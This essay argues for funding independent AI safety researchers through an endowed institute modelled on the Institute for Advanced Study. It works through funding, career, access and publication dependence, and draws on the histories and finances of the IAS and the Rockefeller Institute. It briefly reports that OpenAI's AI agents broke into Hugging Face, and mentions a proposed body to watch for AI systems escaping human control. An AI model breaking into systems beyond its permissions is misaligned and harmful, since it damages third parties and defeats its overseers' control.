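# The Institute for Advanced Study as a model for funding independent AI safety researchers

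## What the proposal is and what independence from a developer requires

The Institute for Advanced Study is a private research institution in Princeton, New Jersey. Louis Bamberger and his sister Caroline founded it in 1930 with a gift of $5 million, and income from its endowment still supports it, along with new donations. According to the Science Philanthropy Alliance, it has 28 permanent professors, called Faculty, and about 200 visiting scholars each year, called Members. Most Members stay for about a year. The encyclopedia entry *Institute for Advanced Study* describes them as working "without the demands of teaching", and the Institute's own *Mission & History* says that both Faculty and Members choose what they study. Abraham Flexner, the first director, wanted a place "under no pressure from any side", so that nothing would push its scholars towards one answer.

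The proposal is to fund AI safety researchers on the model of the Institute for Advanced Study. Donors would give a large sum once, and an institute would invest it and use the returns to pay researchers for a stated number of years. The researchers would not have to teach and could choose their own subjects, including the conduct of developers, the companies that train and sell advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The hope is that researchers who owe nothing to a developer will speak publicly when it does something wrong.

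AI safety research covers making AI systems do what people intend, measuring the dangers of those systems, and judging how developers manage the dangers. Researchers especially need independence for the last of these, because a report that a company skipped a safety test may cost that company a lot of money, which is rarely true of a proof in number theory.

An endowment is capital that a donor gives once and an institution invests, so that the returns pay its costs. The spending rate is the share of the endowment that the institution spends each year. At a rate of 4%, a $500 million endowment provides $20 million a year. A donor who has already handed over the capital cannot hold back next year's instalment, but one who has only pledged it may still be able to withhold it. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price of the company's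 stock market debut in November 2026, as Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. But the company's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable, according to Sataua (2026) in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. An institute waiting for such money therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who promised it.

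A fixed-term appointment is a paid post that ends on a stated date and may or may not be renewable. It gives the holder job security until that date, after which they need another job.

### Who employs AI safety researchers

The AI safety field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put it at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Sorting its entries by employer gives roughly 110 people at four developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta), 135 in government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and 180 in university groups. The rest, about three in five, work for nonprofits and startups. Technical research had been growing by 21% a year and at that rate would reach around 730 full-time equivalents by late 2026.

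These are one person's estimates from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and they are probably too low for developers. One reader estimated that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the table, and the compiler conceded that the method misses staff who work on safety only some of the time. Counting is also hard because the same people can appear at several organisations, as a contractor repeatedly found when mapping the field in spring 2026 for MATS, a training programme. The contractor wrote in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) that DeepSeek and xAI had practically no safety teams. The field would still be small after any plausible correction. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

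The organization that employs a safety researcher is often not the one that funds the work. Nonprofits depend heavily on grants. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, announced that it secured over $30 million from several funders in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). One of them was a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association. Governments pay their own staff and also fund outsiders. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* estimates that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, and that venture investors, who expect a return, put about $268 million into safety startups.

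### Why a developer's own staff may keep quiet

Someone inside a developer is often best placed to see whether it keeps its promises, and has the most to lose by saying that it doesn't. Besides their salaries, many of Anthropic's employees have shares at stake. They cannot sell or give away these shares until spring 2027, Pollard reported, so bad news about the company before then would cost them money. This gives them a motive to stay silent, though it doesn't prove that anyone has.

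In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI also bound departing employees by contract. They had to accept a lifelong ban on criticising the company, or even admitting that the agreement existed, or risk losing vested equity (shares they had already earned) (quoted in Willison, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who left that April after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and, according to *OpenAI Exodus*, accepted the loss of equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth. Weeks later a group of AI company staff publicly complained of "hardball tactics" to stop workers voicing concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*.

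OpenAI has since released at least some people from these terms. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* noted that one was Beth Barnes, the head of research at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Evaluators can't be divided simply into insiders and outsiders, because someone who leaves a developer can still be bound by its contract in their next job. Anthropic used to put standard non-disparagement terms into severance agreements but later dropped them.

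In a milder case, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, at the end of October 2025 for a post at Anthropic that was to start in mid-November. Carlsmith (2025) explained the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, and said that communications staff at both organisations had seen the text before he published it, though he spoke only for himself. Nothing suggests that either organisation asked for changes, and sharing the text may have been only a courtesy. But readers can seldom tell whether such a review constrained the writer, and most writers do not mention whether one took place.

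### Four ways to limit a critic

Researchers outside a developer escape its payroll, but they can still depend on it in four ways:

- Funding dependence: the researcher, or the institution that employs the researcher, needs money that a developer can withhold.
- Career dependence: the researcher has an interest in a later job at the developer under study.
- Access dependence: the research needs models, data, computing or premises that a developer or a host can withdraw. A host is an institution, such as a university, that houses and employs a research group.
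- Publication control: a funder, host or developer has the right to veto, redact or delay findings.

Discussions of independence focus mostly on money. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on developers, recommends moving towards ways of paying auditors that avoid direct dependence on the company they audit, and would bar lead auditors from owning that company's shares. Past funding, special access to data, and collaboration with a company can also bias a result. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), scientists differ over whether to declare these, though most know that they should declare payments and stocks.

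An invented case shows that the four are separate. Suppose a developer, Halden, promises in its published safety policy not to release any new model until it has finished testing whether the model can help with biological weapons. A researcher, Ines, finds that Halden released its latest model nine days before the tests ended.

Suppose first that only funding ties her to Halden. She works at a nonprofit that gets 40% of its budget from Halden in yearly grants. She has no wish to work for the company, all her evidence comes from public documents, and nobody has a right to see her draft. She can publish tomorrow, but in March Halden declines to renew the grant, and the nonprofit dismisses a third of its staff, including the two people who would have checked the next release. Her director can foresee this, and so may ask her to wait or to replace "Halden" with "some developers", even if the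 company has said nothing.

In another case, Ines works at an institute with its own endowment. Her salary is safe, but her appointment ends in eight months, and Halden is hiring more people in her specialty than anyone else. Halden has threatened nothing and may not know she exists. Ines thinks about the interview and decides that the nine days were a technicality and that a different paper would be a better use of her time. Career dependence is the hardest of the four to detect because nobody else hears of the finding, and there is no cancelled grant or angry letter for an outsider to discover.

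Suppose instead that she has a permanent post and no interest in moving. This time the release date is public, but she found the test dates in internal records that Halden let her read through a special account. No agreement restricts what she may write, so she publishes the finding in full, and Halden closes the account. Her first report is unaffected, but when Halden releases its next model, she cannot learn whether the company broke the policy again. Other researchers with accounts have also seen her lose hers. She would be in the same position if she needed Halden's computers to run an experiment.

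Finally, suppose Ines has secure money, a permanent post and her own copies of every record she needs, but she once signed an agreement that gives Halden sixty days to review her drafts and the right to remove confidential information. Halden decides that the test dates are confidential. The paper comes out two months late, with a sentence about "opportunities to improve the timing of evaluations", and readers can't learn from it that the company broke a promise. If Halden had a full veto, there would be no paper. Such rights can also outlast the relationship, as the OpenAI contracts did.

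The four often occur together. A developer that opens its records to researchers can reserve a right of review in the same contract, and a nonprofit's funder may also be its researchers' most likely next employer. Access is the hardest to replace with money alone. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a $7.5 million grant for outside research, acknowledged that work needing the most advanced models and a lot of computing power "is often difficult for independent researchers to explore".

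### One developer or the whole industry

A researcher can be independent of Halden without being independent of the AI industry. If a rival developer pays Ines's salary, it has no reason to object to a report that Halden broke its policy, and may welcome it. But the rival would have a reason to object if she found that the test Halden and all its rivals use misses most dangerous answers, or concluded that the law should require outside testing before any release. Either conclusion would expose every developer to costs and delays. Similarly, if Halden won't hire her, she can work for a competitor, unless all developers avoid hiring public critics.

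Some industry figures do pursue such shared interests. Leading the Future, a political fund that aims to discourage AI regulation in the United States, started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). But the industry's money does not all support that aim. Hashim and Irwin also found that the fund had reported no new donations in the latest quarter, while funds that favour AI safety had become a major force.

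Philanthropy can free researchers from depending on one developer but still leave them dependent on the industry. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit, after OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* reported (Stan, 2026). The grant is not a developer's money, but Coefficient Giving's chief executive expected the next wave of such giving, around $40 billion a year across American philanthropy, to depend on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Stan concluded that independent scrutiny was "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

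Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits and was an early investor in Anthropic, according to a New York Times article excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026). In early 2025 he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved the stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally. He has since said that Anthropic and every other leading developer should slow down. So a stake in a developer does not necessarily stop a donor from criticizing it, but it does expose the charitable money to the share price, and a fall across the industry would reduce several donors' funds at once. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that other major funders were also heavily exposed to AI, and asked how likely the leading developers were to lose some 80% of their value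 or revenue within two years. One respondent relayed a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude but would have guessed higher.

The industry also influences research in ways other than grants. Large technology companies hold the data, the computing power and much of the skilled workforce that AI research needs, as *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) points out, and this affects which questions researchers can ask. Money from outside the industry is not neutral either. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes a body to watch for AI systems escaping human control and calls for philanthropic funding fully independent of the companies under watch. It also warns that AI safety donors have their own assumptions about what the risks are and when they will arrive, and that these could shape what such a body looks for.

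Four questions therefore apply to any arrangement meant to free a critic, and each needs an answer for the developer under study and another for the industry as a whole:

1. Who pays, and can a developer stop the money?
2. Where will the researcher look for the next job?
3. Which models, data, computing and premises does the work need, and who can withdraw them?
4. Who has the right to veto, redact or delay what the researcher publishes?

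## The Institute for Advanced Study

### From a department store to an institute

The Institute's money came from L. Bamberger & Company, a department store in Newark, New Jersey, and one of the largest retail businesses in the United States. Its owners were Louis Bamberger, his sister Caroline and her husband, Felix Fuld. Fuld died in January 1929, and the siblings sold the firm to Macy's later that year. According to Stern's *A History of the Institute for Advanced Study 1930-1950*, Fuld had preferred to found a dental school, but neither his wife nor her brother liked the idea. After his death they settled on a medical school that would favour Jewish staff and students, because they believed that existing schools discriminated against Jews. The more common story is that the siblings planned to found a dental school and Flexner talked them out of it.

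In December 1929 two of their advisers took this plan to Flexner, who had inspected every medical school in the United States and Canada for a famous 1910 report. Flexner expected it to fail. Newark had no university and no hospital that the school could control, and New York's medical schools were close enough to take the best staff and students. He also objected to choosing people by religion. But he understood that the clients had about $30 million to give. He asked the two men, "Have you ever dreamed a dream?", and they left with the first chapter of a book he was finishing on universities.

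Over the next few months Flexner worked through three plans, which Stern reconstructs from the drafts Flexner kept. The first was for the siblings to help an existing university, probably Johns Hopkins, give up teaching undergraduates. The second was for a new university in New Jersey that would award only doctorates. When the siblings returned from a winter in Arizona, they were not ready to pay for a graduate university either, so Flexner decided to admit only people who already had doctorates, as the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research did under his brother Simon. The new institution filed its certificate of incorporation on 20 May 1930.

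The draft for the graduate university included protections against later donors and managers. The university would refuse any outside gift that required it to change its basic aim. It would not spend its capital on buildings, and its professors could elect up to three of the trustees. The siblings liked most of this, but they had Flexner add a clause that let the trustees change the purpose of the money. Donors who include such a clause rely on the judgement of every future board.

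They were also lucky that the sale to Macy's closed in early September 1929, about six weeks before the stock market crashed. By Stern's figures, the sellers received 69,210 Macy's shares and about $11.2 million in cash from another 77,175 shares at $145 each. Macy's shares reached $255.50 that month and had fallen to $17 by June 1932. If the whole fortune had been in Macy's shares and the siblings had waited three years to give it away, there might have been no Institute. Donors who pledge shares in an AI developer run the same risk until they sell them.

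Louis Bamberger and Mrs. Felix Fuld founded the Institute, and its legal name still includes "Louis Bamberger and Mrs. Felix Fuld Foundation". Some popular accounts instead state that the US government, the Rockefeller Foundation and the Carnegie Endowment designed and funded it. The confusion may come from Flexner's earlier career, since he had worked for a Carnegie foundation and then spent fifteen years at a Rockefeller one. The Institute did deal with such bodies after it was founded. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Finding Aid for the Beatrice Stern research files* lists folders on the Carnegie, Ford and Rockefeller foundations and on government contracts, and Rockefeller Foundation grants supported some of the Institute's economists. Government grants now cover less than 6% of its costs.

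### Flexner's argument for undirected research

Flexner (1939), in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, argued that scientists make their most useful discoveries when they are not trying to be useful. He recalled a talk with George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, who wanted to leave his fortune to education in useful subjects. Eastman considered the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi the most useful scientist in the world. Flexner replied that Marconi had been inevitable and had supplied "merely the last technical detail". James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the theory of electromagnetic waves in 1865, Heinrich Hertz had detected the waves some twenty years later, and neither had cared what anyone would do with them.

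Another of his examples is Paul Ehrlich, who as a medical student in Strasbourg neglected his dissections and covered his desk with spots of coloured dye. When his professor asked what he was doing, Ehrlich said he was just trying things out, and the professor let him carry on. Doctors later used those dyes to tell bacteria apart and examine blood cells.

Flexner concluded from such cases that no administrator can direct research of this kind, because nobody can tell in advance which line of work will matter. He recommended finding able people, paying them and leaving them alone. He accepted that this would "free some harmless cranks" and "waste some precious dollars", and he admitted that the waste looked prodigious. But he thought that all the money ever wasted on bacteriology was trivial next to what Pasteur, Koch and Ehrlich had found. He also argued that knowledge, like a symphony, needed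 no such benefits to justify it.

His evidence is weak because he picked his examples from the successes. He did not count the researchers who followed their curiosity and found nothing, or compare them with scientists who worked on assigned problems. Some of his own cases support practical research instead. Pasteur developed theory while working on practical problems with vines and beer, and Frederick Banting found insulin while looking for a treatment for diabetes.

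Even if Flexner was right about physics and medicine, his argument hardly applies to a researcher who checks on AI developers. Ines, the invented researcher, found that the developer Halden had released a model before finishing its safety tests. Her finding is very useful this month, while people are deciding whether to use the model, but will be of little use in fifty years. Flexner wanted scholars to work "without being carried off in the maelstrom of the immediate", in a passage that the Institute for Advanced Study still reprints, but Ines's work is about the immediate. If an institute told her to follow her curiosity, she might produce theoretical work instead of a report on Halden.

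The essay's second argument suits her better. Flexner was writing in 1939, when the German and Italian governments had made universities serve a political creed. He wrote that the real enemy was anyone who tried to mould the human spirit so that it would not dare to think freely. That is a reason to protect scholars from whoever might punish them, whether or not their work turns out to be useful.

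AI safety researchers would find it harder to accept Flexner's claim in the essay that chemists were no more to blame for explosives and poison gas than for "an earthquake or a flood". He argued that politicians and soldiers had misused innocent discoveries. Much of AI safety research assumes instead that people who build a technology can foresee some of its dangers and should answer for them. A donor could copy the Institute's protections without adopting Flexner's view of science.

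### Faculty and Members

The Institute now has four Schools, for historical studies, mathematics, natural sciences and social science. The permanent Faculty runs them and chooses each year's Members. When a Harvard professor who had a stipend to come to Princeton wrote to ask about his duties, Flexner answered, "You have no duties—only opportunities."

Membership conditions vary by School. The Association for Spanish and Portuguese Historical Studies' *Call for Applications* (2024) reprinted the School of Historical Studies' conditions for 2025–26. Applicants needed a doctorate or its equivalent by the end of 2023, and had to send a research proposal of up to 1,500 words and three peer-reviewed publications. Only those who had finished their doctorates in the previous five years needed letters of reference. The stipend was up to $80,000 for the academic year or $40,000 for one term. Members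 also got an office, access to libraries, and subsidised meals and housing, and had to live in or near Princeton. The academic year consisted of two terms of just under thirteen weeks each, from 22 September to 19 December and from 12 January to 10 April.

What happens to a Member on 11 April depends on whether they have another job. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Faculty and Members 2025–2026* (2025) lists each person's home institution but not whether they hold a permanent post there. The first eight Members in its Historical Studies list came from Vanderbilt, Salzburg, Haifa, Bonn, MIT, Harvard, Notre Dame and Cornell, and several were staying for only one term. Eight people from one School are a small and probably unrepresentative sample, since the Institute also takes postdoctoral researchers, who often have no job to go back to.

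The Institute, then, gives a tenured professor on leave time to work, but most of their security comes from their university. If they spent the year writing a book that offended a powerful company, they could still return in April to a salary the company does not control. A postdoctoral Member is much less secure. Universities do much of their hiring in autumn and winter, so a Member who arrives in September without a permanent post may spend much of the stay applying for the next one. The Institute by itself provides security only to its small Faculty.

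This makes the model harder to copy in AI safety, where only about one in six people works in a university group and few of those are likely to have tenure. If an institute gave Ines a one-year Membership, she would need a job when it ended, and Halden might be the most obvious employer. The arrangement at Princeton works because hundreds of universities give Members secure jobs to return to. A new institute would have to provide that security through much longer appointments or permanent posts, or else recruit mainly tenured professors.

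According to its directory, the Institute for Advanced Study considers it vital that Members can express their scholarly convictions "without institutional hindrance or interference", and it avoids making statements except on matters directly related to its founding values. The second policy supports the first, because an institution with no official opinion has less reason to correct its scholars. But if Halden's lawyers wrote to Ines, she would want her employer to say publicly that it stood by her work, and a policy of institutional silence might prevent that.

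### What the accounts show about money

The Institute for Advanced Study's *Financial Statements and Report of Independent Certified Public Accountants* (2025) cover the year to 30 June 2025. The main figures, with those of the year before, are:

| | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investments at year end | $1,190.7 million | $1,251.1 million |
| Operating expenses | $76.0 million | $92.7 million |
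| Taken from the endowment | $48.7 million | $61.9 million |
| Private gifts and grants | $48.7 million | $60.9 million |
| Government grants | $5.6 million | $5.3 million |
| Stipends | $13.5 million | $14.1 million |
| Actual spending rate | 4.44% | 5.12% |

The endowment paid for about two-thirds of the Institute's expenses in 2025. Private gifts totaled $60.9 million, but about $46 million of that went into the endowment, which left about $15 million for everything else. Endowment money, the remaining gifts, government grants, and $5.8 million of income from housing and dining came to roughly $88 million. Expenses were higher, at $92.7 million, but $8.7 million of that was depreciation, which is not a cash payment.

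Stipends took only 15% of the budget. If nearly all of that went to about 200 Members, they received around $70,000 each on average. The rest of the budget went to Faculty and staff salaries, benefits, buildings, interest, libraries and administration. Housing and dining cost $5.7 million more than they brought in, in effect a further subsidy for residents.

The trustees set the spending rate each year and apply it to the market value of the pooled investments. The aim is to give the Schools a steady income while the endowment keeps up with inflation. The trustees budgeted 4.84% for 2025 but spent 5.12%, an overrun of roughly $3 million. The endowment earned about $88 million that year, or 7.4% of its value at the start of the year. After the Institute withdrew its $61.9 million, the remaining return was 2.2%, below the rise in US consumer prices of about 2.7%. The endowment grew by 6% with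 new gifts, but without them it would have lost a little purchasing power, even in a good year for investments.

When spending is set as a percentage of investments, it rises and falls with the market. At 4.84%, investments of $1,251 million allow spending of about $60.6 million. If they lost 30% of their value, the same percentage would allow only $42.4 million, and the trustees would have to cut spending, raise the percentage or find more donors. The Institute for Advanced Study had about $188 million in cash and similar holdings, enough for three years of withdrawals at the 2025 level. It could not easily sell most of the rest, because about 55% of its investments were in hedge funds, many with restrictions on withdrawal, and another 30% were in private partnerships that it could not cash in at will. The accounts list the types of fund but not the companies those funds own, so readers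 can't tell how much of the endowment depends on AI shares, which an institute that exists to criticise AI developers would need to disclose.

Donors still have some influence over the Institute. Four donors provided 31% of its income from contributions in 2025, and four provided 44% the year before. Some of the trustees who govern the Institute are also donors. Donors had promised a further $35.8 million that they had not yet paid. Nearly two-thirds of the Institute's net assets carry donor restrictions, such as a requirement to support one School or to preserve the original gift permanently. A donor could openly favour harmless subjects by restricting a gift to them, and the restriction would still apply after the donor's death.

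Even so, no donor could close the Institute by leaving. If all private and government grants stopped, it could continue at about two-thirds of its present size. A nonprofit that relies on a developer's yearly grants, like Ines's fictional employer, has no comparable security. The Institute started with $5 million and reached this position after 95 years of new gifts and investment returns.

### Tests of its independence

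Four episodes show how the Institute behaved when someone with power over it, or a stake in its work, wanted something.

In 1937 William Claytor, an African-American mathematician, applied to the Institute. Its founders had written to the trustees in June 1930 that appointments and admissions must take no account of race, religion or sex. But the Institute had no building of its own, and its mathematicians were guests in Princeton University's Fine Hall. The university refused to let any Black scholar come to the Institute, and Claytor was not admitted. After the Institute moved into its own building, Fuld Hall, in 1939, the mathematician Oswald Veblen was able to offer him a place, which Claytor turned down on principle.

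The founders' money and written instructions did not help Claytor, because Princeton controlled the premises. Two years after the refusal, Flexner praised the simple life of a young institution and wrote that "bricks and mortar are thus quite inessential" to scholarship, although control of the building had decided Claytor's case. An endowed group of AI safety researchers inside a university would face the same danger if the university disliked its findings or valued a developer's donations.

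The Institute did much better with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. He became its director in 1947, and Stern records that his terms were a salary of $20,000 and retirement at 65, in 1969. In June 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear weapons programme, judged him a security risk and took away his clearance to see secret documents. The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, was also a trustee of the Institute and wanted him gone. Members of the Faculty publicly supported Oppenheimer, and that autumn the trustees kept him on. He remained director until 1966.

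It helped that the Institute did not need the commission's money to survive, and that the Faculty had permanent posts and could support Oppenheimer without fearing for their jobs. A Member in the same trouble would have been easier to remove, because the appointment would have run out in the spring without anyone having to dismiss them. Oppenheimer kept his salary and office, but the trustees could not protect his access to the secret papers on which expert advice about nuclear weapons depended. A safety researcher who loses access to a developer's models could likewise keep a secure job but be much less able to give informed advice.

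The Institute relied on outside sponsors when one of its scholars needed expensive equipment. Between 1946 and 1951, John von Neumann, a mathematician on the Faculty, and a team of engineers built one of the first computers to store its program in memory alongside its data. The Institute had no laboratories and did not want to pay for the whole project, so the armed forces met much of the cost, and the Atomic Energy Commission later contributed too. Von Neumann's group published the design for anyone to use, and other laboratories built copies. But one of the machine's early jobs was a secret calculation for the hydrogen bomb, so outside money paid for both open research and secret work. After von Neumann died in 1957, the Institute ended the project. Its endowment let it manage without the sponsors, but only because it also gave up the computer.

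In 1955 the Institute commissioned Beatrice Stern, an economist who had researched company histories, to write about its first twenty years. She delivered the manuscript in 1964. According to the Institute's archivists, Oppenheimer thought it accurate but worried that it was unflattering and that many of the people in it were still alive. After consulting the board, he decided not to publish it and restricted it to readers inside the Institute. Copies got out anyway, and the Institute has since put the full text online.

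The Institute's director and board had good reason to value free inquiry, yet they held back Stern's true account because it embarrassed them. Stern was working on commission, so this is not evidence that the Institute censored its Members. But an institute for AI safety would also have embarrassing facts about its donors or its mistakes. It should therefore guarantee researchers, in writing, the right to publish their work, including work about the institute itself.

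None of these episodes tested whether donors would tolerate research that could damage their own business, which is the conflict that matters most for AI safety. The Institute never paid a Member to study its donors' business. Bamberger and Fuld had sold their department store to Macy's before they founded the Institute. Its scholars worked on subjects such as topology, relativity and Greek inscriptions, and its economists were not there to study how department stores treated workers or customers. If an AI developer's founders endowed an institute to study AI developers, its researchers would be judging the source of the donors' wealth, perhaps while the donors still held shares. The Institute's long record of academic freedom is encouraging, but it doesn't show how such donors, or the trustees they choose, would react to a damaging report.

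### Whether such freedom makes scholars sterile

The physicist Richard Feynman thought that the Institute harmed the people it was meant to help. In *The Dignified Professor* (Feynman and Leighton, 1985), he describes the professors he had seen there while he was at Princeton in the 1940s, great minds sitting in a lovely house by the woods with no classes and no obligations. He argues that when such people run out of ideas for a while, they have no excuse and start to feel guilty or depressed. Teaching, he says, gives a scientist something worthwhile to do in the meantime, and students' questions bring back problems that he had given up on. He also complained that the professors had no contact with experimenters. The Institute later offered him a special post, half there and half at Princeton University so that he could teach, but he turned it down.

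Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, made a harsher criticism in his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*. He said the Institute had ruined more good scientists than any institution had created, judging by their work before and after they joined. He blamed this partly on fame, saying that people who have done something great no longer want to work on the small problems that great work starts from.

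Hamming's comparison is flawed because the Institute chooses professors who have already done something extraordinary. Most people who have done one extraordinary thing will not do another, wherever they work, and they are getting older. Their later work would therefore usually look worse than their earlier work even if the Institute had no effect on them. Albert Einstein, for example, was 54 when he arrived in 1933, eighteen years after he published the general theory of relativity. A fair test would compare the Institute's professors with equally distinguished scientists who stayed at teaching universities, and Hamming did not offer one.

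The Institute's favourite evidence, its count of prizewinners, is also weak. It lists 37 Nobel laureates among its present and past Faculty and Members, along with 46 of the 64 winners of the Fields Medal and 24 of the 28 winners of the Abel Prize, the two best-known awards in mathematics. But the count includes anyone who was ever a Member, even for a term, and doesn't distinguish work done at the Institute from work done elsewhere. It shows only that the Institute is good at spotting talent or that talented people like to visit.

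Some people with permanent posts and no teaching have continued to produce work at the Institute. Von Neumann built his computer and helped to found game theory while he was on the Faculty. In 1995 Edward Witten, another professor, introduced M-theory, which brought together several versions of string theory. Members can be very productive too. During a themed year in 2012–13, about two dozen mathematicians wrote a 600-page book on a new foundation for mathematics in less than six months. One of them, Andrej Bauer, was amazed that so large a group had worked together so well. These examples refute the claim that the Institute makes everyone unproductive, but we can't tell from them how often it does.

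Feynman's own story also complicates his argument. At Cornell, he could not do research for what felt like years, and he partly blamed the work of preparing good lectures. Feynman and Leighton describe two things that helped. The head of his laboratory told him that the university had taken a risk in hiring him and that he shouldn't worry about results. Then he saw someone throw a plate across the cafeteria and worked out the physics of its wobble for fun, which led him back to the work that won him the Nobel Prize. The story supports Flexner's view that scientists do well when nobody demands results, but also Feynman's view that they need other people around them while they wait for ideas.

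The most serious part of Feynman's complaint for AI safety is about experiments. A mathematician can work well in seclusion, but someone who studies how AI models behave needs to test current models and talk to the people who build them. Without that contact, they may quickly fall behind, even with a secure salary.

Feynman's complaint about guilt and idleness applies less to Members, because their stays are short. Flexner tells of a young mathematician who had fallen behind in his subject and, after a year at the Institute, left with ideas for two papers. He expected the benefit to last five or ten years, after which he planned to return. In the meantime he would have duties and colleagues elsewhere. After a short stay, though, a critic of AI developers would have the problem of finding another job. An institute could solve that with appointments of five years or more, but its researchers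 would then be closer to the position of the professors Feynman pitied, and it would have to find them students, collaborators or experiments to keep them going.

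## The Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research

The Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research in New York employed its scientists for much longer than a year and gave them laboratories. John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil, began funding it in 1901. Its first director was Simon Flexner, a pathologist whose brother Abraham later borrowed ideas from it when he planned the Institute for Advanced Study.

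### From a ten-year pledge to an endowment

Rockefeller started cautiously. In a letter in April 1901, his son, John D. Rockefeller Jr., promised a group of doctors an average of up to $20,000 a year for ten years. The letter left policy and organisation to the doctors' committee, according to *A History of the Rockefeller Institute* (Corner, 1964). Seven doctors and scientists became the first directors, led by William Welch, a pathologist at Johns Hopkins University.

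The Rockefellers preferred not to attach the institute to a university. The son recalled long afterwards that they had wanted the scientists to work in complete freedom. Corner suspects that medical politics also mattered, because the elder Rockefeller's doctor and friend was a homeopath and an alliance with a conventional medical school would have been awkward for him. Rockefeller still paid for a kind of medicine he did not choose for himself, which suggests he could tolerate scientists who disagreed with him.

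The directors had no building, so they began by funding work in other people's laboratories. In a little over a year, to June 1902, they made 23 grants of between $250 and $1,500, totalling $13,200. Recipients could publish wherever they liked but had to send each paper to the directors for approval first. This gave some control over publication to the directors, who were scientists, rather than to the donor. Of the 38 young researchers who received grants in the first two years, at least 22 later held responsible posts in medical research, education or public health. But the directors had picked promising people, many of whom might have done well without the grants.

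The directors also spent about $7,000 on a study of New York's milk, which found that milk sold from open cans in poor districts was full of bacteria. The newspapers made a scandal of the findings, and the city's Board of Health tightened its rules. So Rockefeller's money did pay for research that embarrassed the dairy industry, though not his own industry, oil.

In June 1902 Rockefeller pledged $1 million over ten years. He rejected his son's suggestion to let the directors draw the money whenever they wished, because they might take most of it early. Simon Flexner then agreed to become director at $10,000 a year, a salary meant to be too high for universities to match. He opened temporary laboratories in 1904 and moved into a permanent building in 1906. Corner writes that recruiting was hard at first because the institute had no endowment and no real guarantee that it would last. A new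 AI safety institute with only a donor's pledge would have the same difficulty.

By early 1907 the directors had estimated that they needed about $290,000 a year, and therefore at least $6 million in capital. Rockefeller gave $2.6 million in stocks and bonds that November. He held back the rest until the directors had settled how to govern the money, and gave another $3.82 million in October 1910, two days after his son and the directors signed a contract. The $290,000 was 4.5% of the two gifts combined, close to the share of its endowment that the Institute for Advanced Study spends each year today.

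For its first nine years, the institute had to keep John D. Rockefeller satisfied. In 1908 he agreed to pay for a hospital, in gratitude for Simon Flexner's work on a serum treatment that roughly halved deaths from epidemic meningitis. He could also have withheld money after results he disliked, and the directors still needed several million dollars from him.

The hospital opened in 1910 and gave the scientists their own patients to study. Until then they had depended on other hospitals in the city. An endowment could end this dependence because no single company controlled the supply of patients the way a developer controls its unreleased models.

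### Who controlled the money and the research

The directors argued for about four years over who should control the endowment. Welch wanted a board of trustees with full power over the annual budget, as in most universities. T. Mitchell Prudden, another pathologist among the directors, objected that such trustees could stop any research by refusing to pay for it. Corner thinks Prudden and his allies mainly feared pressure from laymen for quick, practical results.

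Prudden largely won. The 1910 agreement renamed the existing board the Scientific Directors and created a separate board of trustees. The powers of each, as Corner and the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research's *Descriptive Pamphlet, 1937* (1937) describe them, were:

| | Scientific Directors | Trustees |
|---|---|---|
| Could | Appoint researchers, set the research programme, fill three of the five seats on the budget committee, and nominate new Scientific Directors | Hold and invest the endowment, look after the property, fill two of the five seats on the budget committee, and choose new Scientific Directors from the nominees |
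| Could not | Manage the capital or choose the investments | Appoint researchers, choose their subjects, block a research budget with their own votes, or appoint a Scientific Director whom the scientists had not nominated |

The two boards met together to ratify the budget and appoint the institute's director. Scientists had a majority at these meetings too, but it shrank from seven scientists and three laymen at the start to seven scientists and six laymen by 1937.

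The Rockefellers kept a strong position among the trustees. The family could nominate one trustee to represent it, and father and son could appoint two more during their lifetimes. Another seat went to a member of the General Education Board, a separate Rockefeller charity. The first five trustees were Rockefeller Jr., his father's advisers Frederick Gates and Starr Murphy, and two of the scientists, Welch and Simon Flexner. In 1937 Rockefeller Jr. was president of the trustees, and one of his sons was a trustee. By contrast, Wallsten's 2026 proposal for an endowed AI safety institute would keep donors off the board.

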